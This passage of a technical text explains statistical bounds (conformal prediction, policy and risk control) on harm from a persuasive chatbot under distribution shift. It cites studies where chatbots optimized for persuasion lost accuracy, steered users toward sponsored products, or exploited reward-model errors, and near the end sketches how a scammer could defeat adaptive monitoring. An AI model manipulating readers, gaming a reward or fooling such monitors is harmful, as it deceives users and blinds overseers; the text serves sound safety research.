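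A team can run the same kind of test on descriptions instead of errors, for example by ranking how badly each new user sleeps. This could reveal a change in users or subjects before anyone responds to a message. It would detect the increase in bad sleepers but not the effect of the documentary, which changes people's ratings and leaves their descriptions the same.

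## Messages chosen by an optimized system

The system's own choices can also change which messages people see. Suppose a chatbot writes several drafts of each reply, scores them with the neural predictor, and sends the draft with the best score. Readers respond to any given message as they did before, so the change is a covariate shift. But the network's predictions now affect which messages become more common, and some of those predictions are wrong.

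Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one that the GPT-4o model predicted would be most persuasive. With two open Llama models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the GPT-4o model predicted only persuasion.

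### The chosen message has the largest error

Suppose a team wants to keep belief in the insomnia claim low. Its chatbot writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the lowest predicted rating. All 100 drafts would actually lead this reader to rate the claim 85. The network's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent from draft to draft. For a draft picked at random, a margin of 16 points gives 90% coverage.

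The drafts are equally bad, so their predictions differ only because of the network's errors. The lowest of the 100 predictions is about 60 on average, which gives an interval of 44 to 76. This interval rules out any rating above 80, but the reader gives 85. The interval contains the real rating only if none of the 100 predictions is more than 16 points too low, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

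| Drafts per message | Average error for the chosen draft | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 90% |
| 12 | 16 points too low | 54% |
| 20 | 19 points too low | 36% |
| 100 | 25 points too low | 0.6% |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. It appears even when each prediction is right on average, and it resembles the way chatbots exploited errors that all members of a reward ensemble shared. Selection still helps if the drafts' true ratings differ. When those ratings vary as much as the prediction errors do, half of the chosen draft's predicted advantage is real and half is error.

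The direction of the error depends on what the system selects for. If a chatbot sends the draft that looks most persuasive, people tend to believe it less than the network predicted, so ratings that miss the interval tend to fall below it, which is less worrying. Selecting drafts that look safe causes the more dangerous error, where the rating lands above the interval. A filter can also cause this error. If it blocks every draft whose interval extends above 80, and the chatbot keeps writing until one passes, a draft that leads to a rating of 85 will get through after about 60 attempts on average.

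For selected cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest computing the margin only from calibration cases that the same rule selects. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) extends this to many selection rules, such as picking the top few cases from a list. For the chatbot, the simplest version is to run the whole selection during calibration. The team has the chatbot write 100 drafts for each calibration reader, sends the chosen one and records the rating. The calibration errors are then as large as the errors in use, and the margin in the example grows from 16 points to 31.

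Calibrating on people's responses to optimized messages restores exchangeability, but the team has to send those messages before it has any bound on their effects. It also has to repeat the study whenever it changes the chatbot or the predictor. The alternative is to reuse responses to ordinary messages and correct for the difference between ordinary and optimized messages.

### Feedback covariate shift

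*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines feedback covariate shift as a change in which the new inputs depend on the training data, while the response to each input stays the same. Its example is protein design, where a model is trained on measured proteins and then proposes new ones that it predicts will be better.

Weighted conformal prediction needs the ratio of each case's new probability to its old one. Under feedback covariate shift, the new probability depends on a dataset D:

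v(x; D) = (probability of choosing x after training on D) / (original probability of x).

The conformal method weights each of the n + 1 cases by the probability that it was the new one. If reader 7 had been the new case, the network would have been trained on everyone else, which might have led to different messages being chosen. Computing reader 7's weight therefore requires a network trained without reader 7 and with the actual new reader, whose rating the team doesn't know. With 99 training readers and whole-number ratings from 0 to 100, the full method could require a separate network for each combination of 100 cases and 101 possible ratings, or 10,100 networks.

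Keeping a separate calibration set avoids all this retraining. If the team fixes the network and the selection rule first, the choice of messages doesn't depend on the calibration responses, and ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies. The team may also know the weights exactly, because it designed the selection rule. It rarely knows them exactly when the users change.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested this version on proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They trained a neural network on about 7.5 million proteins and used 10,000 others for calibration. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target however strongly they optimized, but the intervals became less informative. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed proteins had intervals of infinite width.

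When a chatbot sends the best of n drafts, no weight can exceed n. A message can be sent only if it is among the drafts, so its probability of being sent is at most n times its probability of appearing in a single draft. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a family of limits on how far this selection shifts the distribution of messages, and the strictest gives the same factor of n. With 20 drafts and a 90% coverage target, about 180 people in the calibration set are enough to keep a new message's own weight from forcing the interval to cover the whole scale.

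Conversations can require much more calibration data than single messages. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged seven turns, and choosing among 20 replies at each turn can make a conversation up to 20⁷ (1.28 billion) times as likely. In the worst case, the calibration set would need over 11 billion conversations. The actual shift can be much smaller if the drafts are similar. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the average logarithm of the probability ratio never exceeds log 2, however many drafts there are.

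### Repeated rounds and the general result

Developers often retrain a chatbot on its latest conversations, so each round of messages depends on all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can handle this, and in principle any other dependence between cases. Let f be the joint probability density of all n + 1 cases in a given order. The weight of case i is the probability that it came last, given the unordered collection of cases:

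weight of case i = (sum of f over orderings with case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

If the cases are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density and each weight is 1/(n + 1). Otherwise, the formula is usually impossible to compute. With 99 people in the calibration set, there are 100! orderings (about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷). The density f also includes the probability of each person's response, which the team is trying to learn.

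The second obstacle disappears when only the choice of messages changes. Each person's response to their message then has the same probability in every ordering, so the response probabilities cancel, leaving only the system's own probabilities of choosing each message. The number of orderings remains a problem. With 100 initial readers and ten further rounds of one reader each, the exact calculation has on the order of 10²⁰ terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate it using only the most recent rounds. With the last three rounds, about 1.3 million terms remain.

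In protein design experiments with a neural network, the approximation kept coverage at the target for ten rounds, while methods designed for no shift or for a single round fell below it. Some of the intervals were infinitely wide, but in a further experiment, limiting how strongly the system could favor any one protein kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

### Limiting the system's choices

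A similar limit can support a claim about harm without any prediction interval. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses what to say in each situation. Let π₀(a | x) be the probability that an existing chatbot sends message a to person x, and h(x, a) the probability that the message harms that person. Suppose the existing policy harms 1% of people, and a new policy π makes no message more than five times likelier for anyone. Then

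harm under π = average over people of Σₐ π(a | x) h(x, a) ≤ 5 × average over people of Σₐ π₀(a | x) h(x, a) = 5%.

The inequality holds even if nobody knows which messages are harmful. It also holds for each person separately, which marginal coverage doesn't guarantee. For example, if the existing chatbot would harm a vulnerable reader with probability 4%, the new one would harm that reader with probability at most 20%.

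The limit is pessimistic, because harm reaches 5% only if all of it comes from messages that became five times more likely. Data on actual harm can justify a looser limit on the messages, and conformal risk control is one way to use such data.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed responses to any loss L between 0 and some maximum B. The team has a setting λ, where a higher value is safer, and n exchangeable calibration cases. It chooses the smallest λ for which

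( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss for a new case is then at most α. Adding B assumes that the new case has the largest possible loss. Suppose λ is the strictness of a message filter, and the loss is 1 if a message passes the filter and the reader rates the claim above 80. With 999 recorded cases and a 1% target, the team can loosen the filter as long as at most nine recorded cases have a loss of 1. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which λ is the margin and the loss is 1 when the response falls outside the interval.

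The proof requires that raising λ never increases the loss in any individual case. A change to a chatbot's policy may not meet this requirement, because making one kind of risky message rarer can make another more common.

### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts conformal risk control to policies. The method has five steps for one round of optimization.

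1. Start with a safe policy π₀ whose average harm is already below the target α. Record its messages and label each one as harmful (1) or not (0).
2. Train an optimized policy π₁ by any method. For each recorded message, compute the likelihood ratio π₁/π₀, which is how much likelier the optimized policy is to send it.
3. For a cap β, define a restricted policy that sends each message with probability proportional to the smaller of π₁ and βπ₀.
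4. Start with the smallest cap and estimate the harm from each restricted policy by reweighting the recorded messages. Count the next message as harmful, with the largest weight it could have. Keep the last cap before the estimate first exceeds α.
5. To send a message, draw a draft from π₁ and accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁). If rejected, draw another. This is called rejection sampling, and it produces the restricted policy exactly.

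Suppose a chatbot can send cautious messages, which harm 0.5% of readers, personal messages, which harm 2%, or alarming messages, which harm 30%. Under the safe policy, 90% of messages are cautious, 9% are personal and 1% are alarming. Under the optimized policy, the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The team has 1,000 labeled messages from the safe policy, and the harm rates in them happen to match the true rates.

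| Cap β | Cautious, personal, alarming | True harm | Estimate, counting the next message | Largest increase in any message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the safe policy) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | none |
| 1 | 75%, 22.5%, 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 60%, 36%, 4% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4 times |
| 5 | 37.5%, 56.3%, 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 6.3 times |
| 20 (the optimized policy) | 30%, 50%, 20% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 20 times |

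With a 3% target, the search stops at a cap of 2. Rejection sampling then discards half of the optimized policy's drafts, including 90% of the alarming ones.

With a cap of 2, some messages can still become four times as likely as under the safe policy, because the capped probabilities add up to only 50% and the method has to double them. A team that wants a firm limit of five times could instead set the cap β to 4 and replace each rejected draft with a fresh one from the safe policy. A message's probability is then at most 4π₀ + π₀ = 5π₀ for every reader, where π₀ is its probability under the safe policy.

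The direction of the search matters because of selection error. If the team estimated the harm for every cap and took the largest one that looked acceptable, it would favor estimates that were too low by chance. Starting from the safe end and stopping at the first failure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case is replaced. With α = 1%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is about 2%. For a strict safety target, this extra term could therefore be as large as the target itself.

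The theorem also assumes exact weights, but in practice Prinster and colleagues estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of messages. After the first round, they replace the full history of policies with a simple mixture, because the exact calculation again involves too many orderings.

### Experiments on other kinds of harm

None of Prinster and colleagues' three main experiments involved influencing people. In the first, they removed doubtful claims from answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, had already written to medical questions. The share of remaining claims that were false stayed at or below each target, from 0.5% to 10%. This tested their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise or fall as a filter becomes stricter. GPT-3.5-Turbo had also labeled the claims as true or false by checking them against reference answers.

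The second experiment did control a policy. A system chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arm movements, wing noise and healthcare use. An artificial rule made some records off limits, and the method kept violations of this rule at the 20% target. In some cases the system's predictions were also more accurate than without the control, perhaps because it wasted fewer choices on forbidden records.

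In the third, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial test based on the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80%. With targets above 60%, control slightly improved the best sequences found. These results support the method's central idea, but the targets in both policy experiments are far above any acceptable rate of harm to people. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) likewise uses samples from an original model to set a threshold for a modified one, but it controls factual error.

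### Assumptions for a persuasive chatbot

The method requires the probability of each message under both policies. A developer can calculate this for an ordinary language model by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. If a model reasons privately before it replies, the same message can follow from a huge number of trains of thought, and the developer would have to add up the probabilities of reaching the message through each one. The developer could treat the reasoning and the message as one action, but the ratios would then be more extreme.

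Ratios become extreme for long texts. If optimization makes each of 200 words just 5% more likely, the whole message becomes about 17,000 times as likely. If that were typical, a chatbot with a firm limit of five on this ratio would send only about one in 4,300 of its optimized drafts and use the safe policy the rest of the time. Over a seven-turn conversation, the same limit allows an average increase of only 26% per turn. The bound would hold, but the developer would lose nearly all the benefit of the optimization, including any harmless benefit.

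The safe policy must also have some chance of sending every message the optimized one might send. Language models usually satisfy this formally, since they give almost any text a tiny probability. But if the safe chatbot sends a kind of manipulative message once in a million replies, 10,000 recorded replies have only a 1% chance of including one. Without one, the reweighted data contain no evidence of harm from such messages. Counting the next message as harmful should stop the search if that message could have a very large weight, but a sample of drafts may not include the rare message with that weight.

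Labeling harm is probably the most difficult requirement, because someone has to judge how a message affected its reader, and the wording alone doesn't show that. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and a largest ratio of five, the allowance for the next message alone requires about 5,000 labeled cases, even if none of them involved harm. Labelers can also miss subtle steering, as GPT-4o-mini did when Williams and colleagues used it to filter conversations. The estimate excludes any harm missing from the labels, and optimization may make that harm more common. However, a firm limit on the ratio also limits this increase. If unlabeled harm affects 0.5% of people under the safe policy, a limit of five keeps it at or below 2.5%.

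Finally, Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment, in which the mix of users and questions and the harm from each message stay the same. Developers can recalibrate when the users change. But people who have come to rely on the chatbot or distrust it may respond differently to the same message, and knowing the message's probability doesn't correct for that.

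## People who change in response to the system

Using a chatbot can change how people respond to it. A reader who has seen ten messages about the herbal pill may start to ignore them. Another may come to trust the chatbot because it once gave good advice about back pain, or distrust it after learning that its owner sells supplements. Others may learn enough about insomnia to recognise the claim as false. When deploying a system causes such changes, the result is a performative shift.

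If only the messages change, reweighting old responses can correct for the change. Under performative shift, people respond differently to the same message, and reweighting can't supply responses that nobody has given yet. The television documentary in the earlier example also changed people's responses, but independently of the chatbot. Here the chatbot causes the change, so updating it to fit people's new responses may change those responses again.

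People don't always become suspicious when they have reason to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products. When the researchers warned participants about this and labelled the products, 55.5% still chose a sponsored one. That was 5.7 percentage points fewer than without the warning and labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. Months of experience with such a chatbot might have a larger effect than one warning.

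### The distribution map and its equilibrium

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American schools that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. The help improves the students' chances of graduating, so the predictions become too pessimistic.

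The distribution map D describes this dependence. For each predictor f, D(f) is the distribution of people, messages and responses once f is in use. Suppose a chatbot shows readers a prediction of the share of other readers who will be convinced of the insomnia claim, and people are more easily convinced if they think others are. If the predicted share is θ, the share who are convinced is 10% + 0.5θ. The team updates the prediction after each round.

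| Round | Stated share | Share convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | none | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Equilibrium | 20% | 20% |

Before deployment, the prediction "not convinced" is right for 90% of readers. At equilibrium it is right for only 80%.

A predictor f* is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on the data that f* itself produces. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when a prediction set C can have guaranteed coverage at that point:

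P( Y lies in C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α, for (X, Y) drawn from D(f*).

They call this equilibrium-valid coverage, and they focus on it because developers often retrain a system until it settles down.

The answer depends on the sensitivity L, which limits how strongly people react to a change of predictor. For every pair of predictors f and g, the total variation distance between the resulting distributions satisfies

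d( D(f), D(g) ) ≤ L × (distance between f and g).

In the example, L is 0.5, because raising the stated share by 10 points raises the share convinced by 5.

### Coverage near the equilibrium

A team doesn't have to reach the equilibrium exactly. Suppose its predictor is within a distance ε of f*. The team stops changing the predictor, puts it into use, collects fresh responses and runs ordinary split conformal prediction on them. Mahrous and Di Pietro's transfer theorem then gives

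coverage at equilibrium ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

The fresh responses come from the distribution that the current predictor produces, so coverage on that distribution is at least 1 − α. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the response. Moving to the equilibrium distribution changes this probability, like that of any event, by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is at most Lε. If the chatbot states 15% when the equilibrium is 20%, ε is 0.05 and coverage falls by at most 2.5 percentage points.

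The loss matters only if the team keeps retraining. If it sticks with the same predictor, new responses continue to come from the distribution it calibrated on, and the full 90% applies. This assumes that the distribution map is stateless, which *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of the field, defines as the same model always leading to the same distribution. Habituation breaks this assumption, because the hundredth message from an unchanged chatbot may have less effect than the first.

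### Why strong feedback rules out a guarantee

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite number of responses can guarantee equilibrium-valid coverage for every distribution map whose sensitivity is at most L, unless it sometimes allows every possible answer. They only need to prove this for L = 1, because a map with sensitivity 1 also satisfies any higher limit.

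The proof compares two imaginary populations, which can be described with the same chatbot. In the first, the share convinced is always slightly higher than the stated share θ. In the second, it is always slightly lower. For some small h,

- first population: share convinced = min(θ + h, 1 − h)
- second population: share convinced = max(θ − h, h).

Retraining raises the stated share in the first population until almost everyone is convinced, and lowers it in the second until almost no one is. At equilibrium, the only useful prediction with 90% coverage is "convinced" in the first population and "not convinced" in the second.

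The team can't reliably tell which population it has. Suppose it can collect 1,000 responses and h is 0.05%. If the chatbot states 50%, an average of 500.5 readers are convinced in the first population and 499.5 in the second. If it states 0.1%, the averages are 1.5 and 0.5. Collecting more responses doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller h gives another pair that is just as hard to distinguish. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulation of such pairs, every run with 5,000 or more responses failed, and more than 99.7% of them produced a set containing both answers.

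This is a worst-case result, so a particular system with L above 1 might still have good coverage. It also concerns the exact equilibrium. If the team left the stated share at 50% forever, the chatbot would be wrong by only 0.05 percentage points in either population. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way to find approximately stable mixtures of models for any distribution map, however abruptly people react. Approximate stability may therefore be possible even when feedback is too strong for a coverage guarantee.

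Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a 2025 proof by Juan Carlos Perdomo that a predictor can always keep its probabilities calibrated, matching observed frequencies across many subgroups, even when people react strongly to its predictions.

### The cost in data

When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but takes more data the closer L is to 1. In the example, the equilibrium share is the 10% baseline divided by 1 − L. If the team's estimate of the baseline is wrong by one point, its estimate of the equilibrium is wrong by two points when L is 0.5 and by ten points when L is 0.9. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many responses. In general, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)².

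| Sensitivity L | Data needed, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times |

Mahrous and Di Pietro's main method matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the training loss is smooth and curved enough. It repeatedly deploys a predictor, collects responses and retrains. It then averages the later predictors to reduce noise and calibrates on fresh responses to the averaged predictor. A second method needs weaker assumptions about the loss, but the data it needs can grow as 1/(1 − L)³, a factor of 1,000 at L = 0.9.

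In simulations with L up to 0.7, bringing coverage within two points of the target took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 responses, or roughly 200 without feedback (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5.

Another test of the method used a public dataset of real credit records, with a formula simulating how applicants would change their details in response to the predictor. As this manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on the original records fell well below the 90% target. The retrained and recalibrated version stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong. The experiment shows that ignoring a known kind of reaction can greatly reduce coverage, but it doesn't show how strongly real applicants react.

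### Sensitivity for a chatbot

Readers usually don't see the neural predictor behind a chatbot, so they can react only to what the chatbot does with the predictions. Suppose the chatbot adds a warning whenever the predicted rating is above a cutoff. Moving the cutoff affects only readers whose predictions lie between the old and new values. If the warning changes the outcome for 20% of those readers, and at most 3% of all readers have predictions within any one point of the 100-point scale, then moving the cutoff by 10 points affects at most 30% of readers and changes the outcome for at most 6%. Measuring the cutoff as a fraction of the scale gives L = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. This follows Mahrous and Di Pietro's calculation for a bank that changes its credit threshold.

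L is harder to interpret for a whole neural network than for a single stated share or cutoff, because a billion network weights have no natural scale. Its value depends on how the team measures the distance between two predictors. If the team switches to a measure that makes every distance ten times larger, L becomes ten times smaller, even though people react exactly as before. The product Lε stays the same, because the changes in L and ε cancel out.

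Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. In the example with stated shares, a team could tell 1,000 readers that 10% of people are convinced and another 1,000 that 20% are. If 15% of the first group and 20% of the second end up convinced, the estimate of L is 0.5. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.83, so the team might need from 1.4 to 35 times the usual amount of data. The pilot also compares only two versions of the system, while L has to hold for every pair. And a small pilot can't reproduce the effect of a chatbot's reputation once millions of people use and discuss it.

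Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world. They note that this could be expensive or unethical and would cover only the models researchers had tried. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults, collected in four waves. Repeated conversations could show whether people become more or less persuadable with experience. To estimate L, researchers would also have to randomly assign people to different versions of the system and wait until their responses settled.

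### Controlling risk at every step

A guarantee that holds only at equilibrium doesn't protect people who use the system before then. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to keep the average loss below a target α at every round. Like conformal risk control, the method adjusts a setting λ, where a higher value is safer, but here people may react to the setting.

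The method starts from a setting with no loss at all, such as a filter that blocks every message. In each round, the team collects data under the current setting and then moves to the lowest λ that satisfies

recorded loss at λ + allowance for sampling error + τ × (current setting − λ) ≤ α.

The last term allows for how people react to the change. The team chooses τ, which must be at least the true sensitivity γ. Li and colleagues define γ as a limit on how far the distribution of losses can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the setting.

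Suppose the harm target is 5%, a filter's strictness is 0.9, and τ is 0.2. On the recorded cases, a strictness of 0.8 would have given a harm rate of 1.5%. Adding 1% for sampling error and 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% for people's reaction gives 4.5%, so the team can loosen the filter to 0.8. A strictness of 0.7 would have given a harm rate of 2%, but the allowance for people's reaction rises to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which brings the total to 7%. The team therefore has to collect new responses at 0.8 before loosening the filter further.

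If τ is large enough and the loss changes continuously with the setting, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss stays at or below α in every round. The method stops when the next step would be very small. The final loss is then also within a chosen distance of α, so the setting isn't needlessly strict.

Li and colleagues tested this on the same public credit data, with simulated reactions. Automatically approving someone who later had serious payment problems counted as a loss. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough to get them approved. With 2,000 cases per round, a target of 30% and δ = 10%, the method kept the loss under control whenever τ was at least γ, which was no more than 1.38. Some smaller values of τ also worked. The target was easy to meet, because half the people in the sample had payment problems and approving everyone would have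 given a loss of only 50%.

A second test limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, a measure that better reflects a concern with rare harm. It needed 10,000 cases per round and used a population in which 6.4% of people had payment problems. The final risk again stayed within its bounds.

Progress would be slow with a strict target. If the target were 1% and τ were 1.38, no step could be larger than 0.01/1.38, or 0.7% of the setting's range. Loosening a filter across half its range would take about 70 rounds of new data, even before allowing for sampling error. The team also has to know what the loss would have been under a looser setting, and for a message filter it could learn this only by showing some people messages that the current filter blocks.

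### Robots that move among people

Engineers face the same problem when a robot's movements affect the people around it. A pedestrian may stop or step back when a car speeds up, so data from slow cars don't show how people will move near fast ones. *SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the car's position and speed in the calibration data, and assumes that a pedestrian's reaction depends only on the current situation and never changes over time. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead recalculates its prediction sets for each possible plan by simulating how people would react, so its guarantee depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

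Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, widen the safety margin before each change of plan.

1. Start with a margin large enough to be safe for the first plan.
2. Carry out the current plan many times and record how far the pedestrian strays from the predicted path. Use these distances to calculate a conformal margin q.
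3. Set the next margin to q + β × (size of the change in plan), where β limits how far a change in the plan can move the pedestrian.
4. Compute the new plan with that margin, and repeat.

The new plan depends on the new margin, which itself depends on the plan. To resolve this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues combine both effects into one number κ. If the margin changes by one metre, the resulting change in the car's plan can move the pedestrian by at most κ metres. The new margin must then satisfy

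new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|.

When q is smaller than the old margin, the smallest solution for the new margin is (q + κ × old margin)/(1 + κ). With an old margin of 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.25, the new margin is 1.2 metres. The 0.2 metres above q covers the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan.

For each update, with probability at least 1 − δ, the data produce a margin under which the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The formula requires κ < 1, and the proof that the margins eventually settle requires κ < 1/3.

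In the first test, a simulated car passed a simulated pedestrian who moved away from it. The team used 1,000 runs per round, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. The margin shrank and settled at about 0.78, while coverage stayed at the 90% target. When they recalibrated each time without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. Recalibrating on recent data was not enough because each new plan changed the pedestrian's behavior again.

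In the second test, a drone flew among five others in a simulator. Its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and coverage stayed above 90%. This is weaker evidence for the method, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and even the simpler methods had no safety failures. The test also used κ = 0.6, which is too high for the proof that the margins settle to apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a related method that repeatedly recalibrates and leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

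In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) adjust the margin during each encounter. They first use conformal risk control to calculate margins from the robot's errors in predicting how safe its next move is. They then train a small network to predict the right margin for the current situation. A filter changes the robot's intended movement only as much as needed to keep to that margin.

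They compared this with a filter that ignores uncertainty about people, using 500 simulated runs in crowds and 100 head-on encounters with one simulated person.

| | Crowd: ordinary filter | Crowd: adaptive margin | One person: ordinary filter | One person: adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 38.8% | 3.0% | 16% | 2% |
| Safety constraint violations | 81.4% | 53.2% | 57% | 15% |
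| Robot reached its goal | 96.4% | 84.8% | 100% | 78% |

Collisions fell sharply, but violations in crowds remained common. The theoretical guarantee covers only one time step, which lasts a tenth of a second in the head-on test. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being safe, an 80-step encounter would still have a 55% chance of at least one violation. The guarantee also applies to the calculated margins, but the robot used a network's predictions of them.

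A model trained on recordings of real pedestrians controlled the simulated people in the crowd. The recordings contain no robots, so the model could not learn how people react to one.

### Why motion is easier to bound than belief

A robot can observe a pedestrian's reaction within seconds, and engineers can repeat an encounter hundreds of times before changing the plan. Effects on belief may take months to become clear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted people again in September 2026 and found that only about 14% of AI's earlier effect on their attitudes remained. In a separate study of donations, they detected no effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. A team that updates its chatbot every week would have to rely on immediate ratings and could miss how these effects change over time.

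Motion is also easier to measure than belief. A camera can record where a pedestrian goes, but belief ratings may improve only because suspicious readers have started hiding their opinions.

Finally, a person can move only a short distance in a tenth of a second, so engineers can give a plausible limit on how much each new plan changes a pedestrian's path. If a team knew that a chatbot update could change anyone's rating by at most 10 points, it could widen a 40-point margin to 50, and every response inside the old interval would stay inside the new one. But beliefs have no such physical limit, and a single sentence might raise someone's belief from 20 to 90.

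The team could allow for a few such people by combining the wider margin with a total variation bound. If at most 2% of readers can change by more than 10 points, the 50-point margin still covers at least 88% of all readers, though the additional people it misses could all be vulnerable.

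## Adaptive adversaries

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who chooses each new case after seeing the earlier cases and intervals. For example, a scammer who sells the herbal pill might take over the chatbot's messages and be able to see the team's intervals. A fixed margin of 40 points would then offer no protection, because once the scammer found a kind of message that moves readers outside their intervals, they could send only that kind, and coverage would fall to zero.

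Some conformal methods still give a guarantee here, but it limits the share of misses over a long series of readers rather than the probability of a miss for the next reader.

### What the adversary chooses and sees

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, define the adversary through a game that repeats every round.

1. The team chooses a predictor and a nonconformity score, and the adversary may see both.
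2. The adversary uses everything that happened in earlier rounds to choose a probability distribution over people, messages and responses. The team sees the person and message drawn from it.
3. The team sets a margin, which gives the interval.
4. The team learns the response.

This adversary is stronger than a real scammer, who can choose the message but not how the reader responds, so a guarantee against it holds no matter how skilled the scammer is. The adversary moves before the team sets the margin, so it can know the team's method but not the result of any random choice the team makes in that round.

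An oblivious adversary is weaker. It fixes the whole series of cases in advance, so it can't react to the intervals.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen the interval after every miss and narrow it slightly after every success. Their method replaces the fixed miscoverage rate α with a working value αₜ, which changes each round:

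αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the response in round t and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. The team sets the margin as in split conformal prediction, but with αₜ in place of α. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The proof shows that αₜ can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the interval becomes the whole scale, which can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and has to miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the changes over T rounds gives

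| share of misses − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ).

With γ = 0.005 and a starting value α₁ = 0.1, the share of misses is within about 0.18 of the target after 1,000 rounds and within about 0.018 after 10,000. These bounds require no assumptions about people or messages, and would hold even if the adversary saw each interval before choosing the response.

The bound is looser than a safety team needs, because its largest allowed deviations come from covering too many responses. The same sum shows that the number of misses never exceeds 10% of the number of rounds by more than (α₁ + γ)/γ = 21, so at most 121 of the first 1,000 intervals can miss, and at most 1,021 of the first 10,000.

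Strict targets make the method easy to disrupt. With a 99.9% target and the same step size, one miss lowers αₜ from 0.001 to about −0.004, and each success adds back only 0.000005. The intervals cover the whole scale while αₜ is negative, so a scammer who causes one miss can make them useless for about the next 800 readers. A step size of 0.0001 avoids this after a single miss, but it allows up to 11 misses above the target instead of one.

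Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Intervals with a fixed α clearly failed at times for four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals performed well for all 12 stocks, and their coverage for those four over 500-day periods stayed within the range expected from chance.

The update needs errₜ, so the team has to learn the true response after every round. Stock prices arrive every day, but most of a chatbot's readers never rate their beliefs. If only one reader in 100 gives a rating, the guarantee applies only to those who do. A scammer who can tell which readers will give ratings could send them harmless messages and mislead everyone else, and the recorded coverage would still look correct.

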